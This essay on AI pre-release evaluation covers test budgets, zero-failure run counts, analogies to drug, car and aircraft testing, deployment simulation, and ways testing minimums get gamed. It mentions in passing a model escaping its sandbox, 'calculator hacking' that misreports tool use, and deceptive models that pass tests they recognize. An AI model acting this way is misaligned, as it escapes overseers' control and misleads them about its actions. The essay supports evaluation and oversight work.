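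UK AISI describes a cheaper stopping point, proposed by Irregular, which is the budget with the lowest cost per success (the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed). This cost is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds, and high again at very large ones because the evaluator pays for long runs that went wrong early on. The minimum is a good way to estimate what an attack would cost, but I don't think it is a safe place to stop testing. Suppose a run costs $2 and succeeds 10% of the time at one limit, and costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time at a higher one. The cost per success is $20 at the first limit and about $33 at the second, so the evaluator would choose the first and might never see the tasks that only the longer runs can solve. An attacker who needs one of those tasks done would willingly pay the extra.

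### Matching what an attacker could spend

The other approach is to give the model at least as much compute during testing as a relevant attacker could. The EU's Code of Practice calls for this but doesn't specify an amount. To set one, an evaluator has to decide who the attacker is, estimate their budget and time, and convert these into tokens and runs.

A hypothetical criminal group with $10,000 could afford 117 runs of 100 million tokens each at UK AISI's figure of $85 per run. If the model succeeded in 2% of independent runs, the group would have about a 91% chance of at least one success, while an evaluator who did ten runs would have only an 18% chance of seeing one. At Breunig's $12,500 per run, the same group could not afford a single full-length attempt, and ten runs would look more than sufficient. The rule adjusts to falling prices only if someone keeps its price figures up to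 date.

Money is one of six attributes Zhang proposes for describing an attacker's capability, along with technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, and time. A group with $10,000 and an expert programmer may get more from a model than one with $100,000 and no expert, so an evaluator who matched only the spending could still underestimate the risk. Zhang also found that developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or define them inconsistently.

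The rule doesn't work when the attacker is a government. According to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. No outside evaluator can match what a state could spend over several years. UK AISI is developing ways to use cheaper runs to forecast how a model would perform with a large budget. This would help, but a forecast based on short runs could miss a jump like the one on The Last Ones.

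It is also of little use when there is no attacker. OpenAI's long-running model broke out of its sandbox while doing an ordinary research task. For failures of this kind, it is better to compare the amount of testing with how much people will use the model after release. If a million people each give the model one task a day, it will make more attempts on its first day than it could in any test campaign, and even a very rare failure will happen to somebody.

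Open-weight models add another difficulty, because the developer can't take them back. An attacker may download the model now and run it in three years on cheaper computers. An evaluator would need to allow for future computing prices, which are much harder to estimate than today's.

Breunig argues that to make a system secure, "you need to spend more tokens discovering exploits than attackers will spend exploiting them" (quoted in Willison, 2026). His argument is about repairing software, where an attacker can use any weakness the defender misses. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model can carry out an attack doesn't have to find every weakness. But the evaluator usually has to test many kinds of attack, while an attacker can put the whole budget into one. The evaluator would therefore need to spend as much on each important kind of attack as the attacker spends in total.

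The two rules work better together. Evaluators could test up to the attacker's budget by default and stop earlier only if both the score and any partial progress had levelled off in both longer and repeated runs. On The Last Ones, an evaluator following this combined rule would have continued past 20 million tokens if the assumed attacker could afford 30 million. A 30-million-token run would have cost about $26 at UK AISI's rate of $85 per 100 million tokens.

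## Working out a minimum from the claim it must support

A plateau or an attacker's budget can help evaluators decide how long each run should be. Before testing starts, evaluators can also calculate how many runs they need, but only for a safety claim about how often something goes wrong, such as "this coding agent deletes files without permission in fewer than 1 in 100 tasks".

### The zero-failure formula

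Suppose the agent deletes files without permission in a share *p* of tasks. The chance that it never does so in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, by the same reasoning as for an attacker's repeated attempts. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p* needs this chance to be 5% or less, which means

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives 299 clean runs for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A good approximation is 3/*p*, which gives 300 and 3,000.

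The 95% means that an agent that deleted files in 1% of tasks or more would get through 299 runs without a failure at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the agent is safe.

Evaluators can convert the number of runs into tokens and days. The table assumes that each run uses two million tokens and takes six hours, and that the evaluator can do 100 runs at once.

| Claim: the agent fails in fewer than | Clean runs needed | Tokens | Running time |
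|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 tasks | 299 | 0.6 billion | 18 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 tasks | 2,995 | 6 billion | 7.5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 tasks | 29,956 | 60 billion | 75 days |
| 1 in 1 million tasks | About 3 million | 6 trillion | About 20 years |

The runs for the 1-in-1,000 claim would fill almost all of an eight-day testing window, leaving hardly any time for debugging or reading transcripts. If the developer let the evaluator do 1,000 runs at a time, the full set would take only 18 hours. The tokens would cost about $5,100 at UK AISI's figure of $85 per 100 million, so rate limits may be a bigger obstacle than money.

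The formula doesn't determine which failure rate to aim for. At a million tasks a day, a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 still means almost 1,000 failures a day, which may be tolerable for badly formatted tables but not for deleted customer databases. Somebody has to decide how much harm is acceptable and estimate how much people will use the model before an evaluator can work out the number of runs.

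The figures also apply only if no run fails. An evaluator who decides in advance to tolerate one failure needs 473 runs to support the 1% claim. If the evaluator decides this afterwards, or adds runs until the record looks good enough, the stated confidence is too high. If the developer fixes the fault that caused a failure, the agent has changed and the evaluator should restart the count.

### What can make the answer wrong

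The formula assumes that each run uses a new task drawn at random from the tasks people will give the agent. Good agent tasks take a lot of work to write, so an evaluator may instead run 30 tasks ten times each. If the agent always deletes files in one type of project and never in others, those 300 runs test only 30 cases, and seeing no failures only rules out the agent failing on more than about 9.5% of tasks.

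The test tasks may also differ from real ones. An agent that behaves well in small, tidy projects might not do so in a company's 20-year-old code. Users may let it work for longer than any test did, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model.

Graders miss failures too. If a grader notices only half of the deleted files, the evaluator will see failures at half the true rate and will need 598 clean runs instead of 299 to support the 1% claim. An evaluator can estimate how often the grader misses failures by planting known ones in the transcripts. But if the grader never recognizes a certain kind of failure, more runs won't reveal it.

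Repeated tasks and missed failures make an agent look safer than it is. Unrepresentative tasks can do the same, but they can also make it look less safe, because evaluators often choose unusually difficult or provocative cases.

### Minimums in medicine, driving and aviation

Regulators in other fields also set minimum amounts of testing, and the formula helps to show what these can support.

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that are not life-threatening. The EU, Japan and the United States agreed on its figures, and the agency's *ICH E1 Population exposure* page still lists it as the current version. About 1,500 people should take the drug in total. 300 to 600 patients are usually enough for the six-month data, and 100 should take the drug for at least a year. If none of those 100 has a serious side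 effect, the developer has "reasonable assurance" that the true one-year rate is no more than 3%. The zero-failure formula gives almost the same answer, 2.95%.

The guideline describes the choice of 100 patients as "to a large extent a judgement", based on the chance of detecting side effects and on what is practical, so regulators did not necessarily calculate the number from the 3% figure. Under the guideline, the trials are not expected to characterize side effects that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. With 1,500 patients, a 1-in-1,000 side effect has a 78% chance of appearing at least once, but doctors would find it hard to tell from a single case whether the drug caused it.

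The year of treatment matters separately from the number of patients. Most side effects first appear within a few months, but some may take longer, so 1,200 patients treated for a month can't replace 100 treated for a year. Evaluators have the same problem with AI agents that might forget an instruction after several days.

The guideline also allows exceptions. Developers need more patients or longer trials if animal studies or similar drugs suggest that harm may appear late. They may also need more patients if the drug's benefit is small, or fewer if few people have the disease. Japan accepted as few as 500 patients in total because it required companies to keep monitoring the drug after approval.

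The think tank RAND calculated a minimum for driverless cars directly from a claim about their safety. Road crashes in the United States kill about one person per 100 million miles driven. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least this safe would take 275 million miles of driving. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, which describes the same binomial method as the formula above, adds that no one could die during those miles and that the exact rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

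The minimum depends heavily on which harm the claim covers. RAND also gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. By the same formula, showing that a vehicle matches human drivers on injuries would take about 3.9 million miles without an injury, roughly a seventieth of the distance needed for deaths.

California requires much less. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rules the state adopted on 28 April 2026. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to operate commercially. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. According to Mondaq, the 2025 proposal would have required a manufacturer to drive its safety-driver miles in the conditions in which it planned to operate, so a company that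 wanted to run taxis in San Francisco could not have collected them on an empty desert road.

US federal regulations (eCFR) require at least 300 hours of flight tests for aircraft with a new type of turbine engine, and at least 150 hours for other aircraft. The tests are meant to provide "reasonable assurance" that the aircraft and its equipment are reliable. UK CAA's *21.A.35 Flight Tests* sets the same two minimums for the United Kingdom.

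| Minimum | What a clean record would rule out, with 95% confidence | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients for a year | Serious side effects in more than 3% of patients a year | Partly a claim, partly convention |
| 275 million miles (RAND's calculation, not a rule) | More than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | A claim |
| 50,000 miles (California) | More than about 6,000 failures per 100 million miles | Convention |
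| 300 flight hours | More than about one failure per 100 hours | Convention |

California's 50,000 miles are far too few to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. A car that caused deaths at 1,000 times the human rate would still probably drive that far without killing anyone. Similarly, showing that an airliner probably crashes less than once in 100 hours would not persuade anyone to board it. Neither regulator presents its figure as evidence for this kind of safety claim.

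These minimums still make sense because regulators don't rely on them alone. California also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. An aircraft manufacturer must show that its design meets the structural requirements and complete ground inspections before flight tests begin. The flight hours can then reveal faults the engineers did not foresee, especially common ones.

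The aircraft rules also require the manufacturer to show that the aircraft it tests conforms to the design it wants approved. Similarly, an AI evaluator needs to test the checkpoint that the developer plans to release. If the manufacturer finds a fault that could make further data meaningless, it must stop and correct the fault before flying again. An AI evaluator who discovers that the agent software is cutting off instructions should do the same, instead of completing the remaining runs to reach a required total.

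### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A developer can't realistically do twenty years of runs to test a claim about one-in-a-million failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to estimate such risks from much smaller tests.

Jones and colleagues' method gets more information from each test question. If an evaluator asks a model a dangerous question once and it refuses, the evaluator can't tell whether it would refuse every time or give a harmful answer one time in 200. Asking the same question many times shows the difference. They call the share of harmful answers the question's elicitation probability. For some short answers, an evaluator can calculate this probability directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

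Most questions have a very low elicitation probability, so much of the risk comes from a few unusually effective ones. As evaluators try more questions, the highest elicitation probability they have found tends to rise at a fairly predictable pace. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the highest-scoring questions, the score rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores from the test and extend it to the number of questions users might ask.

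They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 questions for each. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 questions to predict how likely the most effective question among 10,000 to 90,000 was to succeed. When they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability.

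Across all the settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have been much further off. A simpler statistical method had an average error of about 250-fold. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high because it could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

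A smaller experiment came closer to actual misuse. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each question from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions, instead of calculating the probability of one particular sentence. They forecast whether any question would get such an answer more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

An evaluator could use this method to find a risk that the zero-failure formula would miss. For example, if 900 questions produce no harmful answers, that supports a claim that fewer than about 1 in 300 questions would produce one. At that rate, 90,000 questions could still produce up to 300 harmful answers. The forecast might narrow this range considerably, or show that a few of the 90,000 questions would produce a harmful answer almost every time they were asked.

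The method shares the formula's main weakness, which is that it assumes test questions and real ones come from the same mix. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt their questions to what works, as a determined attacker would. They also checked their forecasts of overall risk only up to 500,000 questions, while popular models can receive billions. They expect the line to extend that far, but checking would have been too expensive.

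Repeated sampling would also take many tokens and much time for agents. If each run takes six hours and two million tokens, running 1,000 tasks 100 times would take 200 billion tokens and 250 days, with 100 runs at once. That is over three times what the zero-failure formula requires for the 1-in-10,000 claim. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the amount of sampling by stopping early on questions that are unlikely to rank among the ten highest. Even so, the method seems best suited for now to questions with short answers.

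### Simulating a deployment

Evaluators can also make the mix of test prompts more like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation. The company takes recent conversations between users and an older model, removes the older model's last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then checks the new replies for misbehavior. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, and can later check the forecast against real conversations.

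This addresses a serious weakness of standard tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most evaluations reveal little about how often a model will misbehave, because they cover too few situations, are unrepresentative, and are easy to recognize as tests. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labeled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

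The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, from sexual content to lying about using tools. Their median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which is like predicting 15 cases per 100,000 replies when the true figure is ten. They also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on 13 cases in which a kind of misbehavior covered by both became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

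The results for GPT-5.4 were weaker. The forecasts beat the assumption that rates would stay the same as the previous model's in only 11 of 20 categories, and were not more accurate overall. The researchers attribute this partly to how little many of the rates had changed. They had also updated the forecasts after the model's release, but before looking at the outcomes.

The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The main cause seems to have been differences between the simulation's software and ChatGPT's. If the software had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI should be able to fix much of this with better engineering, but a developer that relied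 on the original forecast would have badly underestimated how often the behavior occurred.

### A minimum calculated for OpenAI's own claim

Before looking at the outcomes, the researchers also committed to a claim that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in GPT-5.4's conversations above a certain rate. They calculated that rate from their sample size of about 700,000 replies. This is one of the few published cases of an AI developer working out what claims a given amount of testing can support.

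The zero-failure formula would give a rate of about 1 in 230,000. Williams and colleagues used stricter assumptions. They did not expect their automated audit to notice a new behavior from a single example, so they assumed that it would need at least ten. They also allowed for up to ten different new behaviors, and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. This left a chance of 0.5% for each:

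Pr[Binomial(*N*, *p*) < 10] ≤ 0.05 / 10

The left side is the chance that a behavior with rate *p* appears fewer than ten times in *N* replies. With 700,000 replies, the smallest rate that satisfies the condition is 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. A behavior that common would appear about 20 times on average. The required sample is therefore roughly 20/*p* instead of 3/*p*, nearly seven times as large.

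The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehavior, which fits the claim. But the calculation assumes that the audit catches everything that appears at least ten times, and there is little evidence for this. The researchers found that an audit of simulated conversations would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that is only one behavior, and a fairly common one.

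OpenAI acknowledges that the method isn't suited to very rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Supporting a claim about such failures under the researchers' stricter assumptions would take about 200 million replies. OpenAI therefore still considers adversarial tests necessary.

Longer tasks are also harder to simulate. In the main study, the new model wrote only one reply per conversation. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI tried using another model to simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents. When the simulating model also had the original records, the code as it stood at the time, and read-only access to some network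 services, a judge model could hardly distinguish the simulated work from the real.

External evaluators usually don't have a developer's private conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat estimates were less useful for comparing models, and correctly predicted which of two would behave better only 63.9% of the time. An outside evaluator could still generate 100,000 single replies in a short testing window, and a rough estimate from them may be more useful than a precise score on an unrealistic test.

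### Which safety claims allow a calculation

Evaluators can calculate a minimum for a claim about a rate if they can sample from the relevant tasks and recognize failures. Such rates include how often a chatbot invents a source and how often a coding agent exceeds its permissions during ordinary work. Evaluators can also calculate a minimum for a score on a fixed set of questions, as with the 1,000 answers that Chinese providers must check.

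The minimum number of runs can also be calculated for a comparison between models, and it can be large. If the old model fails in 1% of tasks and the new one in 2%, an evaluator needs roughly 2,300 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With only 100 runs of each, a developer seeking the EU's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" could easily miss a doubling of the failure rate.

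For extremely rare failures, the calculation still works but gives a minimum too large to be practical. Knowing this in advance lets the developer make a more modest claim, release the model to fewer people at first, or look for evidence other than failure-free runs.

A claim such as "no expert could get more out of this model" is different because it is about the best possible attempt, not the average one. Suppose ten expert teams try to get a model to design a dangerous pathogen, and all ten fail. If they were a random sample of expert teams, the formula would support a claim that fewer than about 26% of such teams could succeed in the same time. That is already a weak claim, and real attackers are not a random sample. Only one of them has to succeed, and they may work for years, use tools that do not exist yet, or copy a method someone else has published.

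Claims about deception have a similar problem, because a deceptive model could pass any number of runs in which it suspects a test. More realistic tests like OpenAI's make that suspicion less likely, but an evaluator can't calculate how many runs would rule out deception without knowing what the model takes as a sign that it is unobserved.

The evidence for these claims has to come from how hard and how skillfully people tried. METR, for example, recommends that a second team try to improve on the first team's results. A rule can still require a minimum number of runs or days for such work, but that number will be a convention, like the 300 flight hours for a new engine.

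## Meeting a minimum without testing, and rules against it

Developers and evaluators can reach a required number of days, tokens or runs without learning much about the model, even if they have no intent to cheat. The public record mostly shows people in a hurry, testing whichever version was ready in the time left. Under a rule that counted the wrong thing, a hurried evaluation would pass as complete, and a company that wanted to cheat could do so more easily.

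### Days without testing

Some days in a testing period pass without anyone working. According to Chen's list, METR got its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on Tuesday 4 November 2025 and had preliminary findings by Friday 14 November. METR called this a two-week evaluation, but those dates span nine weekdays, including Veterans Day, a US public holiday. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 ran over Easter and included six weekdays. Both teams may have worked through the holidays, and nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the dates because of them. Idle days are harder to document, because public reports usually give only the start and end of a testing period.

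Slow or capped access can also use up testing days. Google and xAI both described their caps to the Future of Life Institute, but it is unclear whether the caps delayed any tests. A cap can easily matter more than the length of the window. For example, if an evaluator needs six billion tokens and the developer allows 200 million a day, the tests will take 30 days, so a 20-day window will end with a third of them undone.

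Missing information has a similar effect, because evaluators spend time working out what the developer could have told them. The amount of help varies. METR tested GPT-4.5 with agent software it had optimized for o1, but for GPT-5.6 Sol it received a guide to OpenAI's own software. No published account gives the number of days such a guide saves.

Early checkpoints are the best-documented problem. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, UK AISI received what Anthropic called "an early snapshot" of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio had to divide its eight days between two checkpoints of GPT-5.5. Anthropic described the Sonnet 4.5 arrangement as "fairly short notice". Developers have an ordinary reason to supply early checkpoints, since they keep improving a model until shortly before launch. But a developer that supplied one version on the first day of a 20-day window and replaced it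 with the release version on the 19th could report 20 days of testing, although evaluators had only two days with the release version.

### Tokens and runs that reveal little

An agent that gets stuck may retry the same failing command for hours. At 50 million tokens per run, 500 such runs would use 25 billion tokens, and evaluators would learn only that the agent gets stuck. Evaluators have documented milder cases, such as the extra tokens that made almost no difference for "Model E", but they weren't trying to reach a token total.

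Easy tasks would be a more convenient way to do that. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, another 1,000 attempts at the short cyber challenges that Mythos Preview already solves nearly every time could use up to 2.5 billion tokens and would reveal almost nothing new. This problem is foreseen but not documented, because the EU, American and Chinese rules don't set a number of tokens for testing.

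Both METR's guidelines and the checklist *model evals for dangerous capabilities* tell testers to check transcripts for broken runs. A broken run still uses tokens and adds to the total number of runs, so a rule that only counted runs would treat it as a valid test.

Near-duplicate questions can inflate a count of questions or runs. China's minimum of 2,000 questions is the clearest place to worry about this, although the worry is again foreseen, not documented. Suppose a provider writes 100 different questions and words each of them 20 ways. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten versions of each question. If the model handles one version badly, it will probably handle the others badly too. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

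*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of answers, *m* is the number of versions of each question, and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to different versions. With 1,000 answers, ten versions and a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample is about 122 answers. If 90% of the answers are acceptable, the margin of error grows from about two percentage points to more than five. A regulator could prevent most of this by counting distinct questions, or by letting someone other than the provider write some of them.

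### Which days should count

The simplest remedy is to count only days of usable access. Before testing starts, the developer and the evaluator would agree on the model version, the speed of access, and the tools and documents the evaluator needs. A day would count if all of these were available for, say, six of its eight working hours. The version matters as much as the speed. *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends giving outsiders at least a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow requests without refusing, and access without the filters that normally screen its answers. An evaluator whose tests require that version cannot run them properly with only the public one.

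The rule should measure what the developer supplied, not how well the evaluator used it. A testing day should still count if the evaluator's own scoring script breaks, because otherwise a badly organized evaluator could hold up a release indefinitely. The day should not count if the script breaks because the developer changed the format of the model's replies without warning.

The minimum testing period would start when the evaluator receives a checkpoint close to the one the developer plans to release, so somebody would have to define "close". Evaluators could rerun a sample of their tests on the release version and compare the results, but a small sample would reveal only large changes. With 100 runs of each version, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 60%, but only about a 30% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%.

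Starting the minimum testing period late in development could also discourage useful early work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model might act inside the company long before its release, and a test of the model alone does not cover the company's monitoring and procedures, on which much depends. In a separate post, Apollo Research proposes that outsiders assess whole training runs, including intermediate checkpoints, the rewards the model received, and how the developer responded to warning signs. A minimum for the near-final checkpoint should therefore be in addition to earlier testing, which is still useful but supports different claims.

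The testing period would restart after a material change. UK AISI's list of reasons to test again is a good starting point for defining such a change. It includes significant model updates, new tools such as web search, training for a specific field, and longer context windows, which let a model read more text at once. It also covers changes outside the developer's control, such as new agent software or a newly discovered way around safeguards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to audit findings in *Frontier AI Auditing*. An auditor would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer held.

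Restarting the testing period after every change would discourage developers from fixing problems. Suppose evaluators find on day 15 of 20 that a safeguard is weak. If strengthening it means losing those 15 days, the developer has a reason to argue that the weakness is tolerable. It would be better to restart the full period only when a change could make the model more capable or alter its behavior broadly. After a narrow safeguard fix, evaluators could repeat the relevant tests and check that the fix broke nothing else. Developers and evaluators may disagree about which changes are narrow, so the evaluator should decide.

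### Logs and certificates

An accurate count of usable days depends on reliable records. For each run, evaluators could log the model version, the task, the start and end times, the tokens used, and why the run ended. They would keep broken runs in the log, marked as invalid, and number all runs in order so that deletions are easy to spot. An auditor could then exclude the broken runs, count distinct tasks, and check whether most of the tokens went to tasks the model already solved every time. The auditor could also compare the log with the developer's server records, which cover the same requests.

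Outsiders can check very little of this today. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that people outside a lab can't confirm that they are using the same system the lab's inspectors tested, or that a published transcript is complete. Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, contrasts this with operating systems, where each component now normally has a hash. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and anyone with the same file can recalculate it and compare.

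A rule could also have the evaluator certify that it had enough time for its purpose, since logs can't show this. The certificate would state how many usable days the evaluator had, which version it tested, and what it could not do. Apollo Research in effect refused to sign such a certificate when it decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released the model anyway, as current practice allows. A certificate would constrain a developer only if the developer had to wait for it before release, or at least had to publish the evaluator's refusal.

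The weakness of certification is that evaluators depend on developers for access. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. An evaluator that wants access to the next model may hesitate to say it had too little time to test the current one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and use standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, so that the process doesn't become "a checkbox exercise". But an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest of the four levels of assurance they define, which is not yet feasible.

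Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, might find certification easier because they can see when a new checkpoint appears and whether rate limits are slowing a test. According to Amodei, Anthropic has begun working with them. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomes the change but warns that it may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Embedded evaluators could also spend 20 days at the company without testing anything.

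### Wang's filed fingerprint

Wang's proposed wait before internal use starts when the developer files a hash with the auditor and lasts X days. The developer calculates the hash from a checkpoint's exact weights, which identifies the version the wait covers.

The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so the developer can file it without exposing trade secrets. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so the developer can't file one for a checkpoint that doesn't exist yet, or switch to another version later and claim that the wait is over. To check compliance, the auditor needs a trustworthy way to calculate the hash of the weights running inside the company. If the developer does that calculation unsupervised, it could just resend the hash it filed.

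Wang considered starting the period at the first checkpoint, at the final one, or at any checkpoint sufficiently similar to the one the developer deploys. A period that starts at the first checkpoint could end before the model has acquired its most worrying abilities, and one that starts at a similar checkpoint requires somebody to judge similarity. Filing the exact weights avoids both problems, but requires a new wait for every version, however small the change. Even a compressed copy that the developer makes to run the model more cheaply could need its own wait, since compression changes the weights.

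Developers would save checkpoints throughout training, so the waits would overlap. If X is ten and a developer files a checkpoint every week, staff get a new version every week that is ten days old when they get it. This burden is fairly mild, which makes the rule easier to accept. If the developer filed a checkpoint every day instead, about ten would be waiting at any time, and a small safety team could not test them all properly. Most might complete their wait with little or no testing, and the hash would not show this because it only proves which weights existed on a certain date. The auditor would also need test logs that carry the same hash.

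The hash also covers only the weights. A company can make a model much more capable by giving it better agent software or more tools, without changing the hash. To make a claim about a complete product, the developer would also need to file hashes of its other components, as operating-system makers do.

Wang's test for which models must wait deals with incentives quite well. It compares a new model with the last one to complete its wait, not with the most recent version. A developer therefore could not escape the rule through a series of small improvements, because they would eventually add up to a substantial gain over the older model.

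Calendar days are less satisfactory. If a developer filed a hash on Wednesday 23 December 2026, a ten-day wait would end on Saturday 2 January. That period includes only five working days in the United States and four in England, and many staff take those off. A company that deliberately timed its filing this way would comply with the rule, though so would one that happened to finish training just before Christmas.

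Wang leaves open whether the period should end after a fixed time or when the developer meets some condition. She also has not set the penalty for wrongly claiming that a model is exempt, or how long the rule-making body would have to confirm an emergency exception. The penalty matters most, because a developer may be willing to pay a small fine to gain months of early use.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that developers be allowed to use a model to build its successor only after the public has used that model for at least 90 days. Ordinary use would expose the model to far more situations than any test team could. But the public would also be exposed to whatever went wrong, so this waiting period can't replace a minimum for testing before release.

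### Time to consider the results

None of these measures of time shows whether the people deciding on release had time to think about the findings. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities, addresses this in one of its 28 criteria. The criterion concerns how long safety teams, or whichever staff are most relevant, had to interpret the results and communicate their conclusions before deployment.

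A developer earns half a point for making some statement about this time and a full point for giving a rough figure, which can be a range of dates, a number of days, or the equivalent in full-time work. McCaslin and colleagues explain that interpreting these tests takes careful attention to many technical details, and that allowing only a few hours or days "signals a hurried approach to risk management".

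Their sample answer shows why the wording matters. In this invented example, a company finishes its tests by 23 December 2024. The evaluation team discusses the results from 1 to 15 January and sends a recommendation to the company's leaders, and the company releases the model on 25 January. The team had two weeks, so a developer that instead reported the 33 days between the end of testing and release would more than double the figure.

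STREAM is a reporting standard and does not measure the quality of the tests, so a company would earn the full point for reporting that its team had one afternoon. The developer also chooses which team's time to report, and would look better if it chose the team that saw the results first. The criterion is still useful, because a company would be embarrassed to publish a time as short as one afternoon, and a regulator that wanted to set a minimum for this stage would finally have figures to compare.

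Other STREAM criteria would help an auditor check a testing window. They require the developer to name the exact version tested, say which safeguards were active, and report the number of runs. In STREAM's reporting template, the developer states whether the tested version was identical to the released one and, if not, how their capabilities are likely to differ. When publishing a detail would be dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving it to an independent third party, which would provide a statement for the report. Evaluators could handle sensitive logs the same way.

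### A 20-day window, audited

Suppose a developer reports that it gave an external evaluator access to its new model for 20 business days, the EU's figure. The evaluator's log is more detailed. Its numbers are all invented, but most of the problems in it resemble documented ones.

| Business days | What happened | Usable days, any version | Usable days, near-final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The evaluator waits for a working login | 0 | 0 |
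| 3–7 | It tests an early checkpoint at full speed | 5 | 0 |
| 8–9 | A rate limit cuts access to a quarter of the agreed speed | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Public holiday in the evaluator's country, but not the developer's | 0 | 0 |
| 11–12 | A near-final checkpoint arrives, but its tools use a new format and the instructions are missing | 0 | 0 |
| 13–18 | The evaluator tests the near-final checkpoint at full speed | 6 | 6 |
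| 19–20 | The developer closes access while the evaluator writes its report | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **11** | **6** |

The developer's count of 20 days is correct by its own calendar, but the evaluator had usable access on only 11 of them, and only six of those were with a version close to the one the public will get. The evaluator could use the other five days, on the early checkpoint, to debug its software and learn where to look. But if the near-final model can work for five days on a single task, six business days leave time for only one round of such runs, and no time to fix a fault and repeat them.

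An auditor might count days 8 and 9 as half a day in total, because the evaluator could have done a little work at a quarter of the normal speed. That would be fairer, though harder to administer. If the developer had kept access open on days 19 and 20, both would have counted even if the evaluator spent them writing, because the evaluator could still have rerun a doubtful test.

The total could also shrink. If the developer gave the model web search on the morning of day 17, only two of the six days would cover the system it planned to release. Under a rule that required 20 usable days on that system, the developer would still have to give the evaluator another 18.

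## Whether a crude minimum is better than none

Because a developer can fill a required period with idle days or useless runs, reaching a minimum proves little about the testing. A minimum could still be worth having if it ruled out evaluations that are too short to be any good. This lower-bound argument has four premises:

1. Below some amount of testing, no team can test a model adequately.
2. A single number can sit near that amount for most models.
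3. A rule containing that number would change what developers do.
4. Developers that now allow more testing would not cut back to the minimum.

### Why some evaluations are too short for any team

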